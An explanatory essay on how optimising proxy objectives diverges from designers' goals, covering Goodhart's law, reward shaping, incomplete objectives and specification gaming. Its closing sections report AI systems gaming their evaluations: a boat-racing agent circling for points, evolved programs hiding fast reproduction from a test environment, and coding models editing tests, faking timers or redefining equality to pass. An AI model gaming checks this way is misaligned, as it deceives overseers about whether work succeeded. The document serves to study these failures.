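Blau and Michaeli's proof needs a definition of realism. Suppose a judge sees one picture, which is equally likely to be real or restored by a program, and has to say which it is. If the restored pictures as a group have the same statistics as real ones, even a perfect judge is right only half the time. The further apart the two groups are, the more often the judge can be right. Blau and Michaeli measure realism by this distance, written d(real, restored), so a lower number means greater realism. The distance doesn't measure accuracy, so a program that ignored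 its input and returned a random real photograph would be perfectly realistic.

They then ask how realistic a program can be if its average distortion may not exceed D:

P(D) = the smallest possible d(real, restored) among programs whose average distortion is at most D

The main theorem is that P(D) never rises as D rises. Relaxing the distortion limit excludes no programs, so the best available realism cannot get worse. For most ways of measuring the distance d, the curve is also convex, so it is steepest at the low-distortion end. A program that is already very accurate has to give up a lot of realism for a little more accuracy. The proof of convexity uses a coin toss to decide which of two programs restores each picture. The mixture's distortion is the average of theirs, and its distance from real pictures is no greater than the average of their distances.

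By itself, that theorem would allow a curve that stays at zero, meaning no conflict. A second result shows that no distortion measure can guarantee this in general, because the best output for a given input depends on how likely each possible original is given that input, not on how common the input is. Suppose half of all inputs come from pixels that are black with probability 0.6, half come from pixels that are white with probability 0.6, and the loss counts wrong pixels. The best program always answers black for the first kind and white for the second. Half of its pixels are black, as in the originals, so by this count its output looks realistic. If the mostly black kind instead makes up three-quarters of the inputs, the same answers are still best, but 75% of the output is black, compared with 55% of the originals. The two matched before only because the inputs were evenly split, and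 even a small change in that split breaks the match.

This argument depends on each input having a single best answer. If several answers tie, the loss can't distinguish a realistic choice from an unrealistic one, and Blau and Michaeli prove that at least one of the lowest-loss programs is unrealistic.

An experiment with noisy pictures of handwritten digits shows that the problem also arises without averaging. A program can avoid blur by returning the single most probable picture instead of the mean. But one in eleven pictures in the collection was blank, while each individual digit picture was very rare. As the noise increased, the most probable picture was more often blank, until blanks dominated the restored image.

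The theorem covers SSIM, LPIPS and any future distortion measure. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) treats it as a strong argument that the artefacts won't disappear as perceptual measures improve.

The theorem leaves room for some distortion measures to conflict with realism less than others, and Blau and Michaeli found that the conflict tends to be milder for measures that capture what a picture shows. For squared error, perfect realism never requires more than the doubling described earlier, and the increase can be much smaller. Suppose a value follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the input is that value plus random noise of the same variance. The lowest possible squared error is 0.5. Multiplying the input by 0.71 gives outputs with exactly the right bell curve and an error of about 0.59, only 17% higher.

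A program that is far from the limit can also reduce distortion and improve realism at the same time, which is why lower pixel error meant better pictures for many years. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 programs for enlarging pictures, using six distortion measures, and found none that combined the lowest distortion with the greatest realism. That fits the theorem but doesn't show exactly where the limit lies, since a better program might have come later. They also scored realism with an automatic measure, not human judges.

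Most importantly for the designer, the theorem applies only to losses that compare an output with its original. A designer can add a separate term for realism:

loss = distortion + λ × unrealism

In practice the second term usually comes from a network that learns to tell real pictures from artificial ones. Raising λ makes the pictures more realistic but less accurate. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes the same idea in compression, where Blau and Michaeli added a limit on how unrealistic the output can be to Claude Shannon's formula for the least distortion possible with a given number of bits. Someone still has to choose λ, and a value that suits a holiday photograph may be dangerous for a medical scan.

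### Weighting mistakes by their cost

Choosing λ means deciding how much one kind of fault matters compared with another. In medicine, the answer is sometimes fairly clear. Missing pneumonia on a chest X-ray can lead to the patient's death, while a false alarm is mostly an inconvenience. If doctors consider a missed case 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it seems natural to weight missed cases 99 times as heavily in the loss.

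Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found that this can backfire. They trained some networks with the 99-to-1 weights in the loss. They trained others with an ordinary unweighted loss and applied the weights to the finished predictions. If there are only two possible diagnoses and the network gives pneumonia a probability of q, the adjusted figure is

99q / (99q + 1 − q)

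so a probability of 2% becomes 67%, and 50% becomes 99%. The formula gives the prediction with the lowest weighted loss for someone who believes q. It is also the calculation behind the 78% for red pixels in the colouring example.

They then scored both sets of networks on the weighted loss, which only the first set had trained on. The table gives averages over five training runs, and lower is better.

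| Class given the extra weight | Weights in training | Weights applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 0.370 | 0.347 |
| Enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) | 0.401 | 0.383 |
| Infiltration (another X-ray finding) | 0.214 | 0.211 |
| Cats, in a set of everyday pictures | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| Maple trees, in a similar set | 0.188 | 0.159 |

In every row, the networks that had never trained on the weighted loss did better on it. In every row except infiltration, their worst run beat the other networks' best run. The benefit to the final diagnoses was smaller. On a score that weights correct answers by importance, pneumonia improved from 0.292 to 0.309, while the averages for enlarged hearts and infiltration didn't change.

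Autor and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two effects of a loss. It determines which answer is best given the network's estimate of the odds, which they call the incentive to choose, and how much improving that estimate lowers the loss, which they call the incentive to learn. "Incentive" is a figure of speech, since a network only follows the slope of its loss. The 99-to-1 weights set the first incentive correctly but weaken the second.

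Weighting the loss can greatly reduce the gain from learning a useful clue. Suppose a network gives everyone in a group of patients a 50% chance of pneumonia, then learns a clue that splits the group into halves with chances of 10% and 90%. Under the ordinary logarithmic loss, the average falls from 0.69 to 0.33. With weights of 1.98 for patients with pneumonia and 0.02 for those without, which have the 99-to-1 ratio and the same total as two ordinary weights, it falls only from 0.056 to 0.039. The improvement is about a twentieth as large because the weighted predictions start near the top of the scale, at 99%, and move only to 92% for one half and 99.9% for the other.

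In one sense it is appropriate that the weighted loss gives so little incentive to learn the clue. A doctor with these priorities would treat anyone whose chance of pneumonia was above 1%, so the clue changes nobody's treatment. But networks learn in small steps, and learning a clue that changes no decision now may help the network learn another that does. Autor and colleagues point out that the weighted loss gives a stronger incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, so weighted training could conceivably do better on problems where the early learning is easy.

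Autor and colleagues' experiments establish the result more firmly than the explanation. Only 0.3% of the training X-rays show pneumonia, so weighting those cases heavily makes training depend on a few images, which could make it less stable. The starting loss was the same for both methods, which rules out a simple difference in scale. Weighted training did beat unweighted training when the predictions were left unadjusted. The doctors' priorities therefore have to enter somewhere, but in these tests it was better to apply them after training.

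The 99-to-1 weights expressed the doctors' priorities exactly, so the objective was right, but it was hard to learn from. The colouring network's rarity weights might also have worked better if they had been applied after training. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained the network with the weights and without them, but did not test applying them afterwards.

### A bonus that can't change the goal

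Designers of reinforcement-learning systems often add reward terms to make learning easier, a practice called reward shaping. An agent riding a bicycle to a distant place may fall over many times before it earns any reward for arriving, so it helps to reward progress along the way. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm found that such a bonus could lead their simulated cyclist to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly.

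A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer first gives every situation, or state, a number Φ(s), called its potential. For the cyclist, this could be minus the distance to the goal in metres. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ by action a is then

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, riding 10 metres towards the goal earns 10 points and riding 10 metres back costs 10, so a loop earns nothing. A bonus that paid for the approach but charged nothing for the return would earn the cyclist 10 points a lap.

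The same cancellation happens on any route. With discounting, the bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The bonus therefore changes every strategy's total by the same amount, so the strategy that was best without it remains best.

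Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus without this form can make a worse strategy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to such bonuses.

A safe bonus can still make learning faster or slower. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning methods, adding the bonus has the same effect on learning as changing the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is. The speed of learning therefore depends on how well the potential is chosen, because the agent has to correct poor initial estimates through experience.

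The guarantee covers only the added term, because the proof takes the original reward as given. If that reward leaves out something the designer cares about, the best strategy under it was already wrong, and the bonus preserves that strategy. Designers add rarity weights and realism terms to change which output scores best, so those terms can't come with this guarantee. In Wiener's bottle factory, a bonus with this guarantee could have helped the machine learn to maximise production sooner, but the owner would still have gone bankrupt.

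## Why does a stand-in measure come apart from the goal when it is optimised?

Russell commented in 2014 that variables missing from an objective often end up at extreme values when the objective is optimised. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes the passage in the context of his concern about machines that make high-quality decisions. On this argument, a better optimiser makes things worse, because a poor one would never reach the extremes.

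A system often gets rid of things its objective leaves out, but not always. If the objective doesn't mention food, the system has no reason to get rid of food unless the food uses up something the system could use to raise its score.

### Ten units of gold and food

Suppose Midas has ten units of wealth to divide between gold, g, and food, f. The true value of a division to him is ln g + ln f, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. He starts with two units of gold and eight of food and wishes for as much gold as possible.

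| Gold | Food | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 0 | unboundedly bad |

The wish works for the first three units, and anyone who judged it then would call gold a good proxy. Moving a little wealth from food (f) to gold (g) changes the true value at a rate of 1/g − 1/f, which is positive until Midas has five units of each and negative afterwards. The score rises by one for every unit of gold up to ten, so it does not show where more gold starts to lower the true value.

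Either of two changes to the story would rescue Midas. If the gold came from a mine that used nothing he needed, he could have the maximum amount and keep all eight units of food. If somebody locked three units of food away, he would finish with seven units of gold and three of food, for a value of 3.04, which is higher than when he started.

### When an incomplete objective must do harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, states this pattern as a theorem. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but a robot's objective includes only J of them (J < L). The person's utility rises with every attribute. Raising any attribute uses up some of a limited resource, so some combinations are impossible. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot keeps raising this proxy objective until it is as high as the resource limit allows.

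If the robot settles on a final state, every unscored attribute must be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to improve a scored attribute. This needn't be a disaster, as the locked food example shows.

The main theorem gives conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy is certain to cause severe loss. First, for any level of utility, the possible states that reach that level must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one unscored attribute must have a low enough floor. Under these conditions, optimising any continuous proxy that rises with its attributes eventually brings the person's utility down to any given level, however low, or below it. This holds whichever attributes the proxy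 scores and whatever method the robot uses. Conversely, if the first condition fails, there is some incomplete proxy that a robot could optimise fully without this guaranteed loss.

The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it, which in the Midas example is 1/g for gold and 1/f for food. If each sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, trades that were worthwhile at first become harmful. In their own example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but score only two of these. Whichever two they pick, total utility rises, levels off and then falls.

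The paper derives remedies under further assumptions about the shape of the utility function and the resource limit. One is to make the robot leave every unscored attribute as it found it, so that any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. This would protect Midas's food, but he couldn't gain any gold, because all ten units are in use and his gold can't rise unless his food falls.

Another remedy is to let the person replace the objective at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This alone doesn't guarantee improvement, since a robot might destroy a huge amount of food for a speck of gold before anyone could react. But if the robot wastes no resources, the person can base each objective on the attributes that currently affect their well-being most, and small enough steps will then make them better off. Midas, for example, would ask for gold until he had five units and then stop.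 The robot must change the world slowly enough for the person to react, and it must not interfere with the updates.

Combining the two remedies works better than using either alone. If the person repeatedly scores the most and least sensitive attributes while the robot holds all the others fixed, the process converges on the best possible state. But the person has to know which attributes matter most at each moment, and the robot has to protect attributes that nobody has listed. The second requirement is hard to meet, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, and it brings back much of the difficulty that made the objective incomplete.

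### Four versions of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits the rewording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

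In 2018 Manheim and Garrabrant identified four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which both *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise. One of them, regressional Goodhart, occurs because the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. For example, if a basketball coach picks players by height alone, they will be less exceptional at basketball than they are in height.

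In extremal Goodhart, optimisation goes beyond the range in which the measure correlated with the goal. Midas's gold tracks his welfare only up to five units. Similarly, the image measure VSI matched people's ratings of existing pictures, but networks trained on it produced ripples.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives question answering as an example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a network that learns to predict quality may rely on length. Choosing answers by its predictions then produces longer answers that are no better.

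In adversarial Goodhart, someone with other aims manipulates the measure. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) mention universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings. An agent can game its own reward in a similar way.

### When a high score is mostly luck

Regressional Goodhart is simple enough to calculate. Suppose each item's score is its goal value plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves (normal distributions) with mean 0 and variance 1. An item scores 4. The goal value and the error have identical distributions, so on average each accounts for half of the score, and the expected goal value is 2. For other variances, the rule is

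expected goal value = score × (variance of goal) / (variance of goal + variance of error)

Anyone who expected the goal value to match the score would be disappointed, but picking the option with the highest score would still be right, because each extra point of score adds half a point of goal value on average. *Embedded Agency* says this variant seems the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule gives how much to discount the score.

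Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption of independence. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b, and their covariance is c, then for very high scores the expected goal value grows in proportion to the score, with the factor

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

As long as a is larger than b, this factor is positive, so selecting for a higher score still selects for a better item.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also prove that the correlation between score and goal among items scoring above a threshold shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. In the example with variances of 1, the correlation is 0.71 across all items but only about 0.13 among those that score above 10. They call this benign Goodhart because the goal keeps improving as the threshold rises. A weak correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring items therefore doesn't show that selecting by score was a mistake.

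The result changes completely if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The table compares the bell-curve error with a heavy-tailed error that has the same mean and variance, and a probability density proportional to 1/(1 + x²)², where x is the error. The goal follows the same bell curve in both cases.

| Score | Expected goal value, bell-curve error | Expected goal value, heavy-tailed error |
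|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

When the true value and the error in a score both follow bell curves, a score of 100 most likely means that each contributed 50. When the error is heavy-tailed, a single enormous error is far more likely than even a moderately exceptional item, so the score is almost no evidence of how well the item meets the goal. At a score of 2, though, the heavy-tailed measure is better, because most of its errors are smaller. A designer who compared the two measures on ordinary items could easily choose the one that fails under heavy optimisation.

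In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the error in a stand-in measure is independent of the goal and heavy-tailed, and the goal's own tail is sufficiently lighter, then selecting for ever higher scores gives items that are no better on average than random ones. They also prove that if the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper bound, the same selection raises the expected goal value without limit.

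A common safeguard is to penalise a system for departing from its original behaviour, but Kwa and colleagues show that this can also fail when the error in the score is heavy-tailed. If a system replaces one output in 10,000 with one whose score is too high by a million, its average score rises by 100 while 99.99% of its behaviour stays the same. With a heavy-tailed error, the original system already produced such outputs often enough that the penalty for producing them slightly more often is tiny.

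Whether real measures have heavy-tailed errors is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues examined how two reward models, networks trained on human judgements to score text, scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a language model. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, although one model's results on random text were ambiguous. They could measure only the scores, not the errors, and could not test every possible text.

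Light tails are also not enough if the size of the error depends on the item's goal value. In an example from the same paper, the goal follows a bell curve with variance 1. The score is exactly right for items whose goal value is below −1 or above 1, but for the mediocre items in between it has a bell-curve error with variance 4. The errors average zero at every goal value, so the score is unbiased. Yet nearly all the highest scores go to mediocre items with large positive errors, because such items are much more common than items whose goal value is truly that high.

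In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other, worse case, a heavy-tailed error depends on the goal so that large errors go with poor items. The expected goal value then falls to its minimum as selection gets stricter. A somewhat lighter tail makes it fall faster, so we can't predict the outcome from the thickness of the tail without also knowing how the error and the goal are related.

### Which proxies are safe to optimise?

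These calculations model optimisation as picking the best item from a set. Skalse and colleagues instead consider an agent that moves from one policy, or way of behaving, to another. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies such that the first scores higher on the proxy and the second scores higher on the true reward. An agent could then raise its proxy score and lower its true reward by switching from the second policy to the first.

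In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom never ranks one choice of rooms above another that the owner prefers. Leaving rooms out is safe here as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room included.

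That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, for a proxy score of 1 and a true reward of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, for a proxy score of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. The proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may choose any probabilities for its actions, it can raise a proxy while lowering the true reward unless the two rank all policies identically. The only exceptions are trivial cases in which one of the two gives every policy the same value. This happens because both rewards are weighted sums of how often the agent does each thing in each situation. Unless the two sets of weights agree, some small change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other. Considering only policies that already score close to the maximum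 on the proxy doesn't prevent this. An unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward in a non-trivial way is guaranteed to exist only if the agent has a finite list of policies to choose from.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses a similar standard, counting a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true order of preference. Almost every practical objective fails that test, and Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a reversal even if no learning process would ever find it, so a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. As they put it, an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing score would rank that policy badly.

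*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a test for hacking that is closer to how designers choose proxies. It requires only that the proxy correlate with the true reward in the situations and actions that a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, produces. Hacking then means that optimising the proxy yields a lower true reward than the base policy does. In normal traffic, for example, higher average speed correlates with shorter journey times. But in the paper's experiments, simulated self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the slip roads, so motorway traffic flowed freely while drivers stuck behind the blocking cars waited indefinitely.

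This definition leads to a guarantee. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and let D measure how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the base policy's. (D is a standard statistical distance called the chi-squared divergence.) If gains are in standard deviations, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × D)]

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy rises by 2. If D is 9, the true reward has risen by at least 0.25. If D is 25, the lower bound is −1.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The same rise in the proxy is therefore better evidence of progress when the agent has changed its behaviour less.

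Laidlaw and colleagues tested a penalty based on D in four simulations, among others. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better).

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Base policy | Proxy optimised freely | Proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: rewards speed, not short journeys | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic: omits the political cost of restrictions | −12.3 | −29.6 | −11.2 |
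| Insulin: puts the cost of insulin before health | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 |
| Watering tomatoes: rewards a spot from which all plants look watered | 5.9 | 2.4 | 9.2 |

In every task, optimising the proxy without the penalty gave worse results than the base policy, while optimising it with the penalty gave better results. The insulin task shows why D has to cover situations as well as actions. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. In this task, penalising only the change in actions gave no improvement over the base policy.

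The table uses the best penalty strength for each task, and finding it required the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. Staying close to familiar behaviour limits how much an agent can gain. In the pandemic task, a policy that Laidlaw and colleagues trained directly on the true reward reached −2.7. Other researchers have tried to correct the proxy itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) offers a proof that its repaired reward is not hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense.

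### Competence as the danger

Russell's argument implied that skill makes a bad objective more dangerous. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make this precise for objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. They compare two uninformed robots. A humanoid robot that acts at random will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursues a randomly chosen objective would rearrange the world to score as highly as it could, and the result might look nothing like the world we know. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between these two baselines.

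They prove that, under conditions they argue are natural, virtually any fixed objective of this kind leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. Avoiding catastrophe through the objective alone would require an impractically large amount of information, measured in bits, about what the designer wants. This holds whether the designer conveys that information by writing code or by supplying examples of human choices. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and also produces valuable outcomes, much as Midas does best if he can make no more than five units of gold.

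The agent in this model finds the exact best plan for its environment. No existing system does this, so the theorem describes a limit and doesn't show when real systems will reach it. The theorem also assumes that the objective stays fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive remedy drops that assumption, but it works only while people can still change the objective in time.

### Health costs and word overlap

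A proxy can fail in practice without a superhuman optimiser. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used algorithm that selected patients with complex health needs for extra help, using their health-care costs as a proxy for need. Sicker people generally cost more to treat, but costs also depend on access to care. Black patients had less access, so the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than their health justified.

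Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one has received $10,000 of treatment and the other only $6,000 because she struggled to get appointments. An algorithm that predicts costs perfectly will rank the second patient as healthier. More data or a larger model wouldn't correct this, for the same reason that better training didn't remove the blur from pictures. The algorithm did its stated job well. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, it predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients.

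Correcting the bias would have raised the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5% (*Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports this less precisely). *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The size of the effect may therefore differ elsewhere. The same article notes that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a fairer and more accurate version. A target that better measures health needs reduces the bias, so the designers could have avoided much of the harm without a better algorithm.

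The health-care algorithm's error did not depend on how hard anyone optimised, but the second case, ROUGE, is a proxy that got worse when it was used as a target. ROUGE is a family of scores that measure how much a machine's summary of an article overlaps with a person's. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both summaries in the same order. If the human summary is "police arrested two men after the robbery", then "two men police robbery arrested the after" gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score. As long as people write the summaries, or a machine learns to imitate them, nobody produces sentences like that, and the overlap gives some useful information about content.

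In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Paulus and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network to raise its ROUGE score. They compared it with a network trained in the usual way, to predict each next word of the human summary, and with one trained on a mixture of the two objectives. They showed people 100 randomly chosen news articles, each with the human summary and the machine summaries side by side. Five people rated each summary without knowing its source.

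The network trained only on ROUGE had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the least readable summaries. The network trained on the mixed objective was rated highest for readability and relevance, and still had a higher ROUGE score than the network trained in the usual way. ROUGE therefore worked better as part of the objective than as the whole of it. The other part kept the summaries close to text that people might write, which is roughly what Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty does for an agent's behaviour.

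*Answers Unite!* (2019) reuses these ratings to check several automatic measures. The probability a language model assigns to the text tracked readability better than ROUGE did, but relevance less well. Measures based on whether a summary can be used to answer questions about the article tracked both better than ROUGE did. But these comparisons use finished summaries, so, as with the image measures, they don't show which measure would be a good target for optimisation.

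### When a proxy is good enough

An engineer might reply, with good evidence, that nearly every useful learning system runs on a proxy and most of them work. Lowering pixel error improved enlarged photographs for years. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice, given some care. They cited a study by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built flawed rewards for nine settings and found hacking in only five. Marklund and colleagues, though pessimistic about the limit of optimisation, say that most of the examples in earlier research are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective.

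The theory suggests when an engineer can rely on an imperfect objective. An incomplete objective does little harm if the things it omits don't compete with the things it scores, or can't get much worse. A noisy score remains useful under strong selection if its errors have light tails and don't depend on the quality of the item. A correlated proxy is a reasonable guide while the system stays close to the behaviour for which someone checked the correlation. An objective that would eventually fail can still work well if optimisation is weak, or if people watch the results and change the objective in time, as engineers can with image networks.

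A proxy can work well until the optimiser improves, so its past success is weaker evidence than it seems. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together during training until the true reward suddenly collapsed and the proxy kept rising. Better optimisation can also produce new behaviour. In one simulation of a running robot, a stronger method discovered cartwheeling, which beat the previous scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

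Monitoring the results helps only if people look at something other than the proxy. The health-care algorithm showed no obvious failure, and its predictions of patients' later costs were accurate for both groups. Researchers found the fault when they compared its scores with how ill the patients were.

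## How does this compare with agents that game their instructions?

An agent that learns by trial and error can also earn a high score without doing what its designer wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". It illustrates the definition with King Midas and with a student who gets good marks by copying someone else's homework. Producing a blurred picture also fits the definition, because the blur has the lowest expected pixel error but is not what anyone wanted.

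Most of the roughly 60 cases that the DeepMind team had collected by 2020 look quite different from a blurred picture. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the block. A fuller reward would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. A designer can easily forget one of these conditions, even though they are obvious to anyone who has watched the arm.

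An agent can also game a sound formula if the designer is wrong about the environment. One simulated robot that was meant to walk instead exploited a bug in the simulator to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues count this as a badly specified task because the designer wrongly assumed that the simulated physics was correct. They expect similar mistakes outside simulators, for example if the designer of a traffic system assumes that the routing software has no security holes.

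A surprising solution isn't necessarily a failure. AlphaGo astonished human experts with a pivotal move in its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Like the robot arm, it had found an unexpected way to score well, but in Go the score is what people want. Krakovna and colleagues say there is no objective way to tell good surprises from bad ones, so somebody has to compare the result with the intended goal.

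### Two older cases

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players generally try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect how well the agent raced, and included the game in a set of tests for racing agents.

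The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after a boat hit them. It steered in a large circle, timed to knock over all three whenever they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. Its score was on average 20% higher than human players', and higher than any boat could earn by completing the course normally. Further training on the same score would therefore not have made it return to the race.

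Clark and Amodei suggested letting the agent imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish, or giving it occasional human feedback. They also proposed training it on many similar games so it could infer what such games usually reward. They warned that if most racing games penalize driving off the road only slightly, the agent might apply the same small penalty in a setting where leaving the road is a disaster.

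The other case comes from digital evolution, in which a computer copies small programs with random changes and lets some copies reproduce more than others. Engineers usually decide which ones reproduce with a fitness function, a score that plays the same role as a reward. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of unexpected results from researchers in the field and compares some of the results to a genie who satisfies the letter of a request in a way nobody anticipated.

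In one of the stories, researchers wanted to keep out mutations that made self-copying programs reproduce faster. Whenever a mutation appeared, the system paused, ran the mutant in a separate test environment, and rejected it if it reproduced too quickly there. Soon the population contained programs that didn't reproduce when they detected features of the test environment, but reproduced quickly in the main one. The researchers removed the features that gave the test away. New mutants then evolved that randomly stopped reproducing, so some passed the test by luck.

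Mutants that happened to stay still in the test environment survived and the system rejected the others, though none of these programs could understand what a test was. Behaviour that looks like deliberate deception can therefore come from selection alone, which matters for how we interpret what more sophisticated systems do.

Another story in the collection closely resembles what language models do now. A program-repair system called GenProg had to fix software so that its output matched a reference file. GenProg deleted the reference file, and the test passed.

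Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, and the DeepMind catalogue also gathers striking cases. Both show how varied specification gaming is, but not how often it happens.

### Language models that cheat on tests

Language models that write software can often edit files and run commands, so they may be able to change the tests as well as the program. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent models were exploiting its evaluations in increasingly sophisticated ways. Models such as OpenAI's o3 interfered with the code that scored them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) mentions one trick in which a model replaced the function that supplies the time, which can make a slow program look fast.

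METR also tried adding instructions to the task. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results:

| Added instruction | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

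Every figure is a multiple of five, which suggests small samples, so the differences between rows may be due to chance. But none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour.

Researchers running studies of this kind have to decide which successes are honest, often by reading long records. Zhong and colleagues avoided the problem by making honest success impossible. They changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while the altered test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. Since a correct function fails the test, any program that passes must have broken the instructions.

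ImpossibleBench told models to follow the written instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of repair tasks in large, realistic software projects where one expected test result had been altered. On short, self-contained problems altered the same way, it cheated on only 2.9%.

The models used four main methods: editing the tests, writing a program that recognised the test and gave a special answer, redefining "equal" so that every comparison came out true, and varying a function's answer based on how often the test had called it. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

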